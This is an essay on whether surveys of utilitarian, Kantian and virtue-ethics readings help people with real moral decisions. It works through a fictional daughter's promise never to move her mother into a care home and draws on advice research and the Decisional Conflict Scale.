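# Do Surveys of Ethical Theories Help People Facing Real Moral Decisions?

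## What a survey of ethical theories offers a person with a decision to make

Moral philosophers have developed several general theories of what makes an act right. People who teach ethics or advise on it often answer a practical question by describing what a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist would each say. A reading is what one theory supposedly implies about one case, and a theory survey presents readings from several theories without choosing among them. Other advisers work from the particulars, which are the facts of the case that bear on what to do, such as what someone promised and why, who can help, and what each person wants. They weigh those facts and reach a conclusion.

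An invented case will make the comparison easier. Ana is a 48-year-old hospital pharmacist who once promised her mother, Rosa, never to put her in a care home. Rosa, now 79, has had a stroke and needs help day and night, though she can still say what she wants. Ana can quit her job and care for Rosa at home, or keep it and move Rosa to a nearby care home. She asks someone what she should do.

Ana is fictional, but KFF Health News' *The Health Care Promises We Cannot Keep* calls promises like hers a common dilemma for family caregivers, who tell a parent "never a nursing home" and then face a stroke or dementia that nobody foresaw. In *Self-Help Groups within Nursing Homes*, a study from northeastern Italy, a working mother of two named Regina remembers telling her mother, "I'll never let you go to a nursing home". After a disease left her mother paralysed, Regina placed her in one and cried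 for a year. Sonja, a daughter in *Care Deliberations of Family Carers of People Living With Dementia*, realised after one night with her father at home that his care would take more than one person. *Entangled in uncertainty*, a study of families living with dementia, found that relatives who had made such promises tended to put off the move until the last moment. None of these people seems to have lacked moral considerations. Regina, for example, knew that she had given her word and that she was worn out.

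### Two answers to Ana

A textbook might treat the case like this:

> A utilitarian would compare how Ana's two options affect everyone concerned, including Rosa's comfort and safety, Ana's health and income, and the patients who depend on Ana's work. If the care home looks after Rosa well and lets Ana keep her livelihood, utilitarianism favours the move, unless Rosa would be unhappy enough there to outweigh those benefits. A Kantian would start from Ana's promise, because she could not will that everyone break promises that become a burden. Yet Kant also forbids treating anyone, including Ana herself, merely as a means. For W. D. Ross, Ana has a duty to keep her promise and a duty of gratitude to her mother, but she also has duties that conflict with these, and she must use judgment to decide which matters most here. A virtue ethicist would ask what a loyal and compassionate daughter would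 do, and would add that loyalty need not mean ruining oneself. Each theory draws attention to something important, but the decision remains Ana's.

An adviser who works from the particulars would begin by asking Ana what Rosa was afraid of when she asked for the promise, and whether anyone could share the nights. Suppose Ana replies that her mother dreaded ending up alone among strangers, and that there is nobody else. The adviser might then write:

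> My advice is to keep your job and move your mother to the home nearby. She needs someone day and night, and one person can't do that for long, even without a job. She feared that you would leave her, but you can visit every day. You will be breaking the promise as you worded it, so she should hear that from you before you sign anything, and you should ask her what would make the place bearable. If she says she would rather have worse care at home than go, we should think again, because that would count for a lot.

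The comparison favors the adviser a little, because Ana answered two questions for the adviser and none for the textbook. A survey written with the same answers would have been more pointed. The adviser could also be wrong. Anyone who thinks a promise to a parent binds more strongly than the advice implies will find it glib, and it contains no argument for letting Ana's limits outweigh her word. The survey at least makes the promise impossible for her to overlook, although the promise was the reason she asked.

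Real advice columns reach conclusions too, sometimes on very few facts. In Broadview's *Am I betraying my parents by placing them in assisted living?* (2025), a reader says she promised her aging parents never to put them into assisted care, but looking after them herself is currently impossible. The columnist, Ashley Moyse, who teaches medical ethics at Columbia University, tells her that she can honour the commitment by letting others step in, and that caring for parents without the time or skill can strain them as well as her. Moyse draws on Ecclesiastes and Proverbs and names no ethical theory. But Moyse takes the reader's word that home care is impossible, and the whole answer depends on that. Ana couldn't use the answer as it stands, because she could resign.

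### The theories a survey draws on

Utilitarians judge an act by what it does for the happiness or well-being of everyone affected. Compost Collective's *Moral Theories* (2025), a chapter of a bioethics textbook, gives John Stuart Mill's formula as "Actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". To apply it, a person adds up the pleasure and pain that each option would bring to everyone and takes the option with the best total. Act utilitarians do this sum for each act. Rule utilitarians do it for general rules, so they could favor a rule of keeping promises even where breaking one promise would do some good. Other utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, which could matter for someone like Rosa, who might prefer a hard life in her own kitchen to a comfortable one elsewhere.

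Deontology is the view that some acts are right or wrong in themselves, whatever their consequences. Its best-known defender, the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, thought that people could work out their duties by reason alone, using a principle he called the categorical imperative. In one version, a person must act only on a maxim (the personal rule behind her act) that she could at the same time will as a universal law. Lying promises fail this test because they work only if people generally keep their promises, so a liar cannot consistently will that everyone make them. In another version, a person must always treat people as ends and never only as means.

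The British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed several basic duties instead of a single master principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Taxonomy of Theoretical Work in Bioethics* lists them as fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (not harming people), justice, beneficence and self-improvement. Ross called them prima facie duties. Many philosophers now prefer the term "pro tanto duty" for a duty that always has some weight but that other duties can outweigh. Theories of this type generally have no fixed ranking, so a person has to judge which duty matters most in each case.

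Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, holds that the right act is what a person with virtues such as courage, honesty and compassion would do in the circumstances. A virtue often lies between two extremes, as courage does between cowardice and rashness. Finding the right point takes practical wisdom, which people acquire through upbringing and practice. Compost Collective concede that virtue ethics offers guidance on how to live but not necessarily on what to do about a specific dilemma.

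### Where people meet theory surveys

Surveys of ethical theories usually appear in the first chapter of a textbook. Many introductions to bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, cover at least the basics of these theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*. Summers (2008) gives a typical overview in *Health Care Ethics*, before the book turns to practical topics. Students then learn to write their own surveys. An exercise in a bioethics textbook from Cambridge University Press splits the class into three groups to work out whether a virtue ethicist, a deontologist and a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results) would allow therapeutic cloning. In Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Case Study III*, students read about a death and list the features that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractarian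 (someone who bases morality on what people could agree to) would each find relevant.

Some surveys are very short. The review page in Queensborough Community College's *Relativism Reconsidered*, part of an online ethics textbook, gives most theories a single line, and feminist ethics gets one word, "Caring". The reader must then pick a theory, and the advice on how to do it comes down to "Choose wisely." Philip Pecorino and Stephen O'Sullivan, who wrote the page, warn that a person who uses one theory today and another tomorrow is really an egoist, choosing whichever theory gives the outcome he already wants, so the reader has to settle on one principle for good.

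A fuller example is NYU Division of Medical Ethics' *Conceptual Foundations of Bioethics* (2020), a chapter for high-school students about an imaginary family. David Cleaver has permanent brain damage after a heart attack, and his relatives meet to discuss his respirator. One son cites the commandment against killing. The other counts the cancelled appointments, the mounting bills and the relatives who have put their lives on hold. A sister wants everyone to support one another. Another sister asks how doctors have treated other patients in this state, and a brother wants the Cleavers to act like the kind of people they are. The chapter then matches each view to a theory: divine command, consequentialism, the ethics of care, casuistry (reasoning about a new case by comparing it with settled ones) and virtue ethics. It explains each theory and gives some objections. None of the relatives is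 a Kantian, so students add one as an exercise.

The chapter teaches the theories well. It presents them through people who need something, and a sixteen-year-old could remember them. But Cleaver's wife, Monica, mentions a fact that the others do not. Her husband left an advance directive, a document setting out the care he would want if he could no longer speak for himself. She says it states very clearly that he does not want doctors to extend his life artificially. Much later, the chapter does identify respect for the patient's autonomy as the critical principle in his case. Soon afterwards, though, a discussion question asks what the family would do if he had written a clear directive against the respirator, which treats the fact most relevant to the decision as hypothetical.

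Professional training uses the same format. In *Occidental Engineering Case Study*, part of a series from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, McFarland asks how general duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, become specific obligations in an engineering case, and what to do when nobody could meet them all. These are almost exactly Ana's questions. McFarland then goes through several representative theories, reasoning that each offers insights.

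It is harder to tell whether families encounter surveys of ethical theories in hospitals. An ethics consultation is a hospital service that helps staff, patients and families with a moral question about a patient's care. Under the approach that the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities endorses, the consultant clarifies the issues, helps people talk to one another, and suggests a range of ethically acceptable options with a rationale for each. This somewhat resembles a survey of theories, but it presents options instead. The consultant draws on law, hospital policy, the scholarly literature and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "presumably also" moral theory. That wording is weak evidence that patients, families or staff hear about the theories themselves.

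Chatbots now use the vocabulary of ethical theories. In January 2025 Compost Collective asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for an example of a deontologist in pop culture. Claude generated a paragraph on Taylor Swift, attributing her decision to re-record her albums to a categorical belief that artists should own their work. Compost Collective commented that re-recording also brought Swift higher royalties and that most artists lack the freedom to do it. Because the request named the theory and asked for an example, the exchange doesn't show what a chatbot would write to Ana.

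### Applying a theory to a case

All of this assumes what philosophers call the "applied model" of applied ethics, in which someone takes a moral theory to a practical problem and expects it to provide a resolution. In its most ambitious form, the model starts with a very abstract principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative. A philosopher derives more definite principles from it, such as that one must respect the autonomy of rational agents. The philosopher then derives rules from these principles, such as a rule against enrolling patients in research without their informed consent. The rules yield verdicts on cases, for example that the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government doctors left Black men untreated, was unethical. Ana might reason from the categorical imperative to a duty to keep promises, and from there to the verdict that Rosa should stay at home.

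Queensborough Community College's *Introduction*, the opening of a medical ethics textbook by Pecorino, describes the whole field as the application of general ethical principles to medicine. One of its cases concerns a surgeon who smells of alcohol and drops his scalpel. Pecorino reports that a student asked how practical any of this is when a nurse who stands up for her beliefs in such cases may lose her job and possibly her license. He answers that a nurse who protects her job is already applying an ethical principle, egoism, and that students of ethics should try to move beyond it. This answer still treats ethics as the application of principles. It identifies the principle behind the nurse's temptation to protect her job, but it doesn't do much to help her decide whether to report the surgeon.

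Bioethics took up the model in the early 1970s. New machines had raised questions for doctors, such as whether a patient on life support was still alive and who should get a life-prolonging machine when there weren't enough for everyone. *My Academic Engagement With Engineering Ethics*, an academic's recollections, describes physicians and nurses beginning to seek help from philosophers at this time. The philosophers were willing to help and hoped that their knowledge of theory had prepared them for real problems. Some built whole positions on one theory. Joseph Fletcher argued as a utilitarian about genetics in 1974, and Alan Donagan wrote on informed consent in a Kantian spirit in 1977.

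It is easy to see why an ethical theory would appeal to Ana. People's ordinary moral habits usually work well enough, but when they fail, it is natural to want something more systematic. A theory could also provide a standard for settling conflicts between everyday duties, which was one of Henry Sidgwick's arguments for utilitarianism in 1874. Ana's duties conflict, so if Sidgwick was right, she needs a theory more than most people do.

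High hopes for any single theory did not last, partly because nobody could show which theory should prevail. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp, a rule utilitarian, and James Childress, a Christian deontologist, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became the field's most influential book. They began, as Shea recounts, by contrasting the two kinds of theory, and argued that both support the same four principles: respect for patients' decisions, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. But a diagram in the first edition gave many readers the impression that judgments derive from rules, rules from principles, and principles from theory. From the third edition, in 1989, Beauchamp and Childress traced the principles to a morality that all serious people share rather than to high theory. The chapter of theories at the front of the textbook remained, however.

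A theory survey repeats the applied model with several theories but doesn't reach a decision. For a convinced utilitarian, the model at least promises an answer. Ana isn't convinced of any theory, so the survey leaves her with several readings and no way to choose among them. Compost Collective acknowledge that applying a theory to a dilemma does not give straightforward answers. They recommend treating the theories as descriptions of different aspects of morality, so that a student who tries several will see more of the problem. This may well be the best case for the practice, but it makes the survey a way to understand a problem rather than an answer to Ana's question about what to do.

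Does a survey of ethical theories help someone in Ana's position decide, and does advice that weighs the particulars and reaches a conclusion help more? Several relatives in *Entangled in uncertainty* felt deep relief when a professional decided that the move to a nursing home had become inevitable, which suggests that someone else's conclusion can matter a great deal to an exhausted family. But people can feel relieved by bad advice, and a survey that irritates Ana might still show her something that a confident adviser missed.

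## Finding out what the person is asking for

Whether a survey of ethical theories helps Ana depends partly on what she wants from an adviser. People who ask "What should I do?" may want a verdict, but they may also lack a fact, want to hear that a choice is acceptable, or have already decided and dread the next step. An adviser can often tell which by listening to what they say next or asking a question or two.

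In another fictional example, Marcus runs a warehouse team. His manager has told him in confidence that the company will lay off one of his staff, Dee, in the spring. On Friday Dee mentions that she is about to take out a mortgage. Marcus asks a friend what he should do.

### Six requests behind one question

Sometimes the person lacks a fact, and you can tell because her answer depends on it. Ana might say that she would move Rosa tomorrow if she knew that someone at the home would come quickly when Rosa called at night. Then she needs to ring the home. Marcus may not know whether the decision about Dee is final, or whether his manager would let him warn her. A theory survey can't supply these facts. It can show that a fact matters, as the textbook's utilitarian reading did with the quality of the home, but Ana probably knew that already.

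When duties conflict, more facts don't settle the matter. Ana has visited the home and accepts that she can't manage alone, but she still comes back to "but I promised." Marcus owes his manager confidentiality, and he also thinks he owes Dee a warning before she borrows money she may not be able to repay. A survey suits this kind of request better than any other kind. In the reading from Ross, Ana has two real duties and can't fulfil both. That is what is troubling her, and someone who has been calling herself selfish might find it useful to hear. She would still have to decide which duty matters more.

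Other hard choices involve no conflict of duties. Suppose Rosa has agreed to move, and there are two good homes, one near Ana's apartment and one with a garden. Ana wouldn't blame anyone for choosing either, and she talks about what Rosa would enjoy rather than what she owes Rosa. A survey could reassure her that either choice is permissible under most of the theories, but she is asking which home is slightly better, as a utilitarian would.

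A person who wants permission already has a preferred option, and she asks about herself as much as about the option: "Would I be a terrible daughter if I kept my job?" A survey of theories is bad at answering this because one theory may permit her choice and the next forbid it, and Ana would probably remember the Kantian objection. The columnist Ashley Moyse gave his reader a much better answer when he told her that letting others step in could honour her commitment. But the question is a real one, and an adviser who gives permission only to be kind hasn't answered it.

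People who want to justify a decision they have already made tend to use the past tense and have an answer to every opposing reason. Suppose Marcus has told Dee and now wants to hear that he was right. He can find that too easily in a survey, since one of its theories will usually support whatever he did. Pecorino and O'Sullivan warned against changing theories to suit the outcome in this way. But there is nothing wrong with wanting to justify a decision to someone who deserves an explanation. If Ana moves Rosa, she will have to give her reasons that Rosa could accept, and the name of a theory is unlikely to be one of them.

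Some people know what is right but have trouble doing it. When the adviser asks Ana what she thinks, she says without hesitating that her mother has to go to the home, and then that she can't face telling her. Marcus believes he should ask his manager tonight for permission to warn Dee, but he is afraid of his manager. Another account of what makes acts right wouldn't help either of them, and it could do harm by reopening a question they had settled and giving them a respectable reason to wait. Ana would get more from a friend who offered to sit with her while she told Rosa.

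The adviser has to ask what the person wants, because general signs of indecision don't distinguish these requests. *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993), the guide to a questionnaire about difficult decisions, lists signs including going back and forth, dwelling on what could go wrong, putting the decision off and questioning one's own values. Ana might do all of these whether she lacked a fact or lacked the nerve. *Ottawa Personal Decision Guide for Two* (Stacey, O'Connor and Jacobsen, 2015), a worksheet for two people facing a decision together, includes good questions about which option each person prefers, whether anyone is pressuring them, and whether they want to share the decision, make it themselves after hearing other views, or leave it to someone else. A person who wants to hear other views first may have some patience with a survey, but one who wants somebody else to decide will have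 very little.

Misjudging what someone is asking for can backfire. In the four consumer studies in *Reactance to Recommendations*, unsolicited advice that contradicted people's first impressions led some of them to do the opposite on purpose. Choosing a home for one's mother is very different from choosing a product, but Ana might react similarly if an adviser argued with her when she only wanted help telling Rosa.

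### What people ask about

Online forums give some idea of the moral questions people have in ordinary life. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers say whether they were in the wrong. The researchers read roughly 500 posts and listed 29 types of dilemma, more than one of which could apply to the same post. They then recruited 1,227 people to label 5,090 posts, and trained a language model on those labels to classify the rest.

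The most common type, in 44.2% of posts, was doing something that another person in a relationship disapproves of. Possible overreactions appeared in 35.7%, failing to do what someone wanted or expected in 24.0%, and broken promises in 9.0%. Ana's dilemma would probably count as both a broken promise and a failure to do what her mother expects. The list also includes concealing something, which Marcus would do if he kept quiet, and giving away a secret, which he would do if he spoke.

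Reddit's users are young, so Yudkin and colleagues also asked 510 people, chosen to match the US population, to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. The types that were common on Reddit were mostly common in this group too (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match), although accidental harm was now the most common. Broken promises appeared in more than 10% of these accounts.

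These dilemmas are unlike the ones psychologists usually study. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, for instance, participants had to say whether they should push a stranger onto the tracks to save five people from a runaway trolley. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, based new dilemmas on historical events, and their participants found these more realistic and less absurd than the standard ones. But even historical cases can be remote from daily life. *Algorithm charts moral culture in 100k dilemmas*, an ANU article about another study of the same forum, points out that people rarely face life-and-death decisions on train tracks or in operating rooms.

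Ethics textbooks do somewhat better. The Cleavers, arguing over a respirator, are at least a family, and Ross's duties of fidelity and gratitude fit a broken promise to a parent very well. But a class that debates therapeutic cloning is discussing a policy, and no student has to live with the person affected. More than 80% of the Reddit posts involved an identifiable relationship, such as a mother or a boyfriend. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, the study that the ANU article describes, sorted the forum's threads into 47 topics and found that most combined at least two, such as family and money. A reading that deals only with Ana's promise would miss half of such a dilemma.

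We can learn less from the forum about what people want from an adviser, because it attracts people who want a verdict. Someone who needed a fact about a care home would ask elsewhere. Nautilus reports that the moderators describe the forum as a place to "finally find out if you were wrong" in an argument. Some users ask "Would I be the asshole?" about something they haven't done yet, but most ask about the past, and the researchers also asked their US sample about the past.

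The votes do bear on permission, though. On average, 31% of the verdicts, weighted by how many users endorsed them, went against the person who had acted. The figure for failing to do what someone else expected was 23.6%, the lowest of all 29 types. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people may worry about saying no more than they need to. Ana might take some comfort from that, but the voters had heard only one side of each story, and Rosa would have her own side to tell.

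### Which kinds of advice people prefer

Research on advice has mostly treated it as a recommendation to choose a particular option. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, compared that with four other kinds of help. Ana's adviser could offer any of the five:

| Kind of help | What Ana might hear |
|---|---|
| Recommendation for an option | "Move her to the home." |
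| Recommendation against an option | "Don't quit your job." |
| Information about the options | "The home lets you visit at any hour." |
| Help with the process | "Score each option on the things that matter to you." |
| Social support | "This is a horrible choice, and I'm sorry." |

They ran two experiments using policy capturing, a method in which each participant rates many versions of a situation and the researchers work out how much each feature affects the ratings. *How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that in the first experiment, hundreds of students read about decisions such as which job to apply for, with different combinations of the five kinds of help, and rated how satisfied they would be if a friend had advised them in that way. They liked all five, but consistently preferred information about one or more of the options. In the second experiment, new students imagined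 that they had asked an expert where to put a new store, how to lay off staff, or how to invest an inheritance. They also preferred information, but they particularly liked a recommendation for a specific option too, especially in the investment scenario.

This supports the survey less than it first appears to. The survey informs Ana and leaves the decision to her, but it mostly gives information about theories, and the students wanted information about their options. Chang's (2014) thesis *Is It Best to Have It All*, which Bonaccio supervised, gives the example of an adviser who says that one job has better benefits and the other more chances of promotion. A theory survey is closer to help with the process, though unlike a scoring system, it doesn't produce an answer. Neither experiment offered students a theory survey, so we can only guess how they would have rated one.

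The experiments don't clearly favor the adviser who reaches a conclusion, either. Ana asked for advice, as the students in the second experiment imagined doing, and asking may make a recommendation more welcome. But Dalal and Bonaccio suggested that advisers should at least provide information along with any recommendation, and the letter to Ana gave her some reasons but not much information about the home. All these ratings measure how satisfied students expected to be with advice about invented decisions, most of which had little to do with morality. They can't show which kind of advice would have led to a better choice.

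### What it means for advice to help

Even an adviser who understands Ana's request could help her in one sense and fail her in another. The adviser might help her reach a decision, make a better one than she would have made alone, understand the reasons on each side, defend her choice to other people, or feel less distressed.

These don't always go together. Regina, the working mother in Italy, reached a decision and was miserable afterwards. After reading a survey, Ana might be able to explain clearly why promises bind people and still not know whether to keep hers. Marcus could defend his silence to almost anyone by citing company policy, without having thought about whether the policy should apply to Dee. If he then found out how much she stood to lose, he might make a better decision but feel worse afterwards.

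Better decisions are the hardest of these to measure. *Ottawa Decision Support Framework (ODSF) Decisional Needs Coding Manual* (Hoefel, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) treats a good decision as one that is informed and matches what the person values most. This makes sense for a patient choosing between two treatments for her own back. But a son who cares most about inheriting his mother's savings could study every care home in the county, choose the cheapest, and meet both criteria. To say that Ana decided well, someone has to judge what she owed Rosa, and people disagree about that. It is much easier to ask Ana how she feels about the decision.

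### The Decisional Conflict Scale

Health researchers usually ask using the Decisional Conflict Scale, the questionnaire explained in O'Connor's manual. *The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality* (Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie, 2018) reports that 63 of the 105 studies in a major review of patient decision aids used it.

The questionnaire first asks which option the person prefers and lets her answer "unsure." She then responds to sixteen statements. Three are about information, such as "I know the benefits of each option." Three are about whether she is clear on what matters most to her, and three are about whether she has enough support and advice and is free from pressure. Another three are about how certain she feels, such as "This decision is easy for me to make." The last four are about whether her choice feels informed, whether it shows what is important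 to her, whether she expects to stick with it and whether she is satisfied.

Each answer scores from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree." The researcher adds up the answers, divides by 16 and multiplies by 25, which gives a total between 0 and 100. Someone who answers "agree" to every statement scores 25, and someone who answers "agree" to half of them and is neutral about the rest scores 37.5. In the manual, O'Connor uses these two scores as thresholds, associating scores below 25 with carrying out a decision and scores above 37.5 with delaying it or feeling unsure about going ahead.

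A low score doesn't show that the decision was good, because all sixteen answers are the person's own impressions. The manual labels the two ends of the last group "good decision" and "bad decision," but no statement in that group tests what the person knows, and none of the sixteen is about how the choice affects someone else. Ana could score close to 0 after reading one glossy brochure and persuading herself that Rosa had forgotten the promise. It is easy to mistake these impressions for a measure of the decision's quality. *Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women’s Decision-Making*, a 2025 review of breast-screening tools, for example, explains a score of 100 as extremely high conflict "or poor decision process."

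O'Connor cites a study in which, for each one-unit rise in their score, people were three times as likely to fail a test of what they knew about their options and five times as likely to express regret. So people who feel badly informed often are, but a link across a group of patients can't show whether one confident person has her facts right.

Good advice can also lead to a worse score on the scale. When two options are nearly equal, a person who understands them properly should feel unsure, and her answers to the three statements about certainty will then raise her score. Kaltoft and colleagues looked at 20 trials that reported all five groups of statements. In five of them, people who had used a decision aid felt less certain than people who had received usual care, and in three of those five they also felt better informed. The aids in these trials may have improved decisions by making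 people less sure, although the scores alone can't confirm this. Kaltoft and colleagues are promoting a rival questionnaire, but they were not the first to object. In *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids* (2007), Nelson, Han and colleagues argued that decision aids should stop aiming to reduce decisional conflict. Misra-Hebert and Kattan, who defend that aim, replied to a later critic that temporary conflict is fine if it eventually leads to certainty about the choice.

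If they are right, it matters a great deal when researchers hand out the questionnaire, and *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* found that most studies don't report this. In the same review, 87% of the decisions were ones people made for themselves, whereas much of what Ana has to decide concerns Rosa's life. A theory survey might well raise Ana's score on the evening she reads it, by convincing her that the promise still matters. The higher score wouldn't show whether the survey was good advice, since a badly written leaflet could have the same effect.

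## Working out what each theory says about the case

The textbook gave each theory a sentence or two about Ana and left out the reasoning. When you fill in that reasoning, each theory's reading of the case depends on things the textbook omitted, many of them facts about Ana and Rosa.

### The utilitarian sum

To conclude that Ana should move Rosa, an act utilitarian needs to list the options and the people they affect, score how each person fares, and estimate a probability wherever the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one point is the same amount of well-being for Rosa as for Ana. If Ana resigns and cares for her mother at home, Rosa gains 6 points and Ana loses 5, a total of +1. In the care home, Rosa gains 4 if she settles and loses 4 if she doesn't. The chance that she settles is 0.7, so her expected score is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−4), or 1.6. Ana keeps her job and gains 2. The total for the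 move is +3.6, which is higher than +1, so an act utilitarian would choose it.

These numbers are made up, and it doesn't take much to reverse the result. If *p* is the chance that Rosa settles, the total for the care home is 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) + 2 = 8*p* − 2. That equals the +1 for staying at home when *p* is 0.375. Below that, Rosa should stay where she is. She should also stay if the chance is still 0.7 but Ana would mind giving up her job less than she expects, losing 2 points instead of 5, because home then totals +4 and the care home +3.6.

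| What changes | At home | In the care home | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | +3.6 | Care home |
| The chance that Rosa settles is 0.3 | +1 | +0.4 | Home |
| Ana loses 2 at home instead of 5 | +4 | +3.6 | Home |
| Settling in a place she didn't want scores 0 for Rosa instead of +4 | +1 | +0.8 | Home |
| Ana gets too tired to care well, and Rosa gains 3 at home instead of 6 | −2 | +3.6 | Care home |

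The score in the fourth row depends on whether a utilitarian counts pleasure or satisfied preferences, but the textbook wrote as if all utilitarians would agree. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* describes a third kind, who counts a list of good things.) If Rosa settles but would still rather be at home, a utilitarian who counts pleasure could leave her score at +4. One who counts satisfied preferences might put it at 0, and would then advise Ana to keep Rosa at home.

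The textbook also compared only two options. A course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi states the principle more strictly: an act is right only if no alternative has higher utility. If Ana could afford a night carer and cut her hours, at +5 for Rosa and −1 for herself, the total of +4 would beat both of the textbook's options, so the move would be wrong even though it was better than resigning.

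Probabilities also complicate the case. Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* distinguishes consequentialists who judge an act by its actual results from those who judge it by its expected value. If Rosa moves and never settles, the actual total is −2, which is worse than the +1 she and Ana would have had at home. Judged by actual results, Ana acted wrongly, even though her choice had the higher expected value. That may be a reasonable judgment afterwards, but nobody can use it to advise her beforehand.

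None of these sums includes the promise. It can count only through its effects, such as Rosa feeling betrayed or Ana feeling guilty, and whoever sets the scores has to remember to include them. A rule utilitarian would instead ask what would happen if people generally kept promises like Ana's, and what would happen if they made an exception for care that one person can't provide. To answer that, she would need evidence about many families, which Ana doesn't have.

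The theory does add the instruction to count Ana's well-being exactly as much as Rosa's. Someone who has been ignoring her own well-being might need to hear that, and someone who thinks a promise puts Rosa first would reject it. But most of the work in the table goes into estimating the scores. To estimate whether Rosa would settle in the home, Ana would need to ask Rosa and people who know the place.

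### Two maxims for the same move

Kant's test applies to a maxim, so the first step is to write one for Ana. The textbook's is roughly "I will break a promise when it becomes a burden." If everyone acted on this maxim, everyone would know that promises last only while they are convenient. A promise to look after someone in old age would be worthless, because people want it for the time when keeping it is hard. Soon nobody would ask for such promises or believe them, so Ana would have no promise to break.

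The contradiction is less neat than with a lying promise. A liar needs people to believe him to get the money, whereas Ana could stop getting up at night even if no one believed promises anymore. But if she moves Rosa, she will depend on the home's promise that someone will come when Rosa calls, so she can't will that the staff break it whenever it becomes a burden. The maxim therefore fails, and she must not act on it.

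The maxim "I will ask for release from a promise when I can meet its purpose another way" passes Kant's universal law test. If everyone followed it, promises would survive, because the person who received the promise could always say no. People already make such requests often. The maxim also fits Kant's formula about treating people as ends, since Rosa still decides whether to hold Ana to the promise.

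To act on the second maxim, though, Ana has to know what the promise was for. Rosa feared ending up alone among strangers, so Ana has to judge whether daily visits would deal with that fear. Then she has to ask Rosa to release her from the promise, and Rosa may refuse. The maxim covers only asking, so Ana can't use it to justify moving her mother after a refusal. She would need a third one, perhaps "I will break a promise, after asking for release, when keeping it takes more than one person can give." I don't think it's obvious whether this maxim passes the test. People could still rely on promises up to a limit, which suggests it passes, but Rosa might think it was just a more polite version of the first maxim.

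### Anscombe's objection

Ana could sign the same admission papers on any of these maxims. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought this was a serious problem for Kant. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she called his rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of an action. She wrote that Kant felt so strongly about lying that it never occurred to him that a lie could be relevantly described as anything else. "Breaking my word," "getting my mother a nurse at night" and "keeping my job" might all be true of Ana's one signature. Imperial (2025) writes in *Rething Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* that an action can be good under one description and evil under another.

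A person could also cheat by adding details to the rule. If everyone acted on the rule "A 48-year-old pharmacist may break a promise to a mother who has had a stroke," promising would not suffer, because the rule applies to hardly anyone.

Anscombe made the same complaint about Mill. On her account, he held that a person should follow a principle based on utility, such as keeping promises, when it is the only one her action falls under. If the action falls under none, or under several that conflict, she should calculate the consequences. But Anscombe pointed out that if an action falls under one such principle, people can almost always describe it so that it falls under others. If Ana describes the move only as breaking a promise, Mill would tell her to keep Rosa at home, but if she also describes it as getting a sick woman proper nursing, he would tell her to calculate. An act utilitarian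 who always calculates avoids this problem, since the totals stay the same however Ana describes the move.

Kantians have taken the objection seriously, and O'Neill, in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, made it the subject of the first chapter of a book. One reply relies on the definition of a maxim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) glosses as, roughly, the intention on which a person acts. If that is right, Ana has to test the maxim she is really acting on, not whichever description sounds best. A friend could help her find it. If Ana would still move Rosa even if the only home with a free bed were three hours away and she could visit once a month, then Rosa's fear isn't guiding Ana, and her maxim is closer to the first one. The trick with the pharmacist fails too, because Ana's age has nothing to do with why she wants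 to move her mother.

I think this reply works well for cheating but less well for carelessness. If Ana had forgotten the promise, her intention would be to find her mother good care, which passes the test easily, but she would still be breaking her word. Some Kantians therefore add that people need training in which features of a situation matter morally before they can form a maxim worth testing, and that a maxim that leaves out a promise to one's mother isn't ready to be tested. That is plausible, but it means Ana has to recognize that the promise matters, and understand what it was for, before she applies the categorical imperative.

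### What loyalty, honesty and compassion ask of Ana

*Virtue Theory and Abortion* (Hursthouse, 1991) starts from the usual formula of virtue ethics, that a right action is what a virtuous agent would do in the circumstances. Hursthouse says that this premise gives no guidance by itself, though many short readings stop there. She says the same of the premise that a right act follows a moral rule, until someone explains what a moral rule is. So she adds that a virtuous agent is someone who has and exercises the virtues, and that a virtue is a character trait a human being needs to flourish or live well.

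She offers rules for deciding what to do that use the names of the virtues and vices. Every virtue gives an instruction, such as "act honestly," and every vice gives a prohibition, such as "do not act cruelly." Ana can ask whether she would be acting kindly or unkindly if she signed the papers today, without having to imagine what Socrates would do about his mother's nights. The vices may be more useful to Ana than the virtues, because there are so many words for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) lists several dozen, including inconsiderate, short-sighted, disloyal, cold and grudging. "Grudging" could apply to Ana if she kept her promise to the letter but resented her mother every day.

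Loyalty is the strongest argument for keeping Rosa at home. Hursthouse, in *Om dydsetik*, a Danish translation of passages from her later book *On Virtue Ethics*, says that a virtuous person would keep a deathbed promise even if breaking it would benefit people who are still alive, because she is true to her word. Virtue ethics can therefore be strict about promises like Ana's, though Rosa is still alive and can release her. Loyalty also involves more than keeping to the wording of the promise. If Ana moved Rosa into the home and visited only at Christmas, she would be disloyal in just the way Rosa feared, but she might not be if she came every day.

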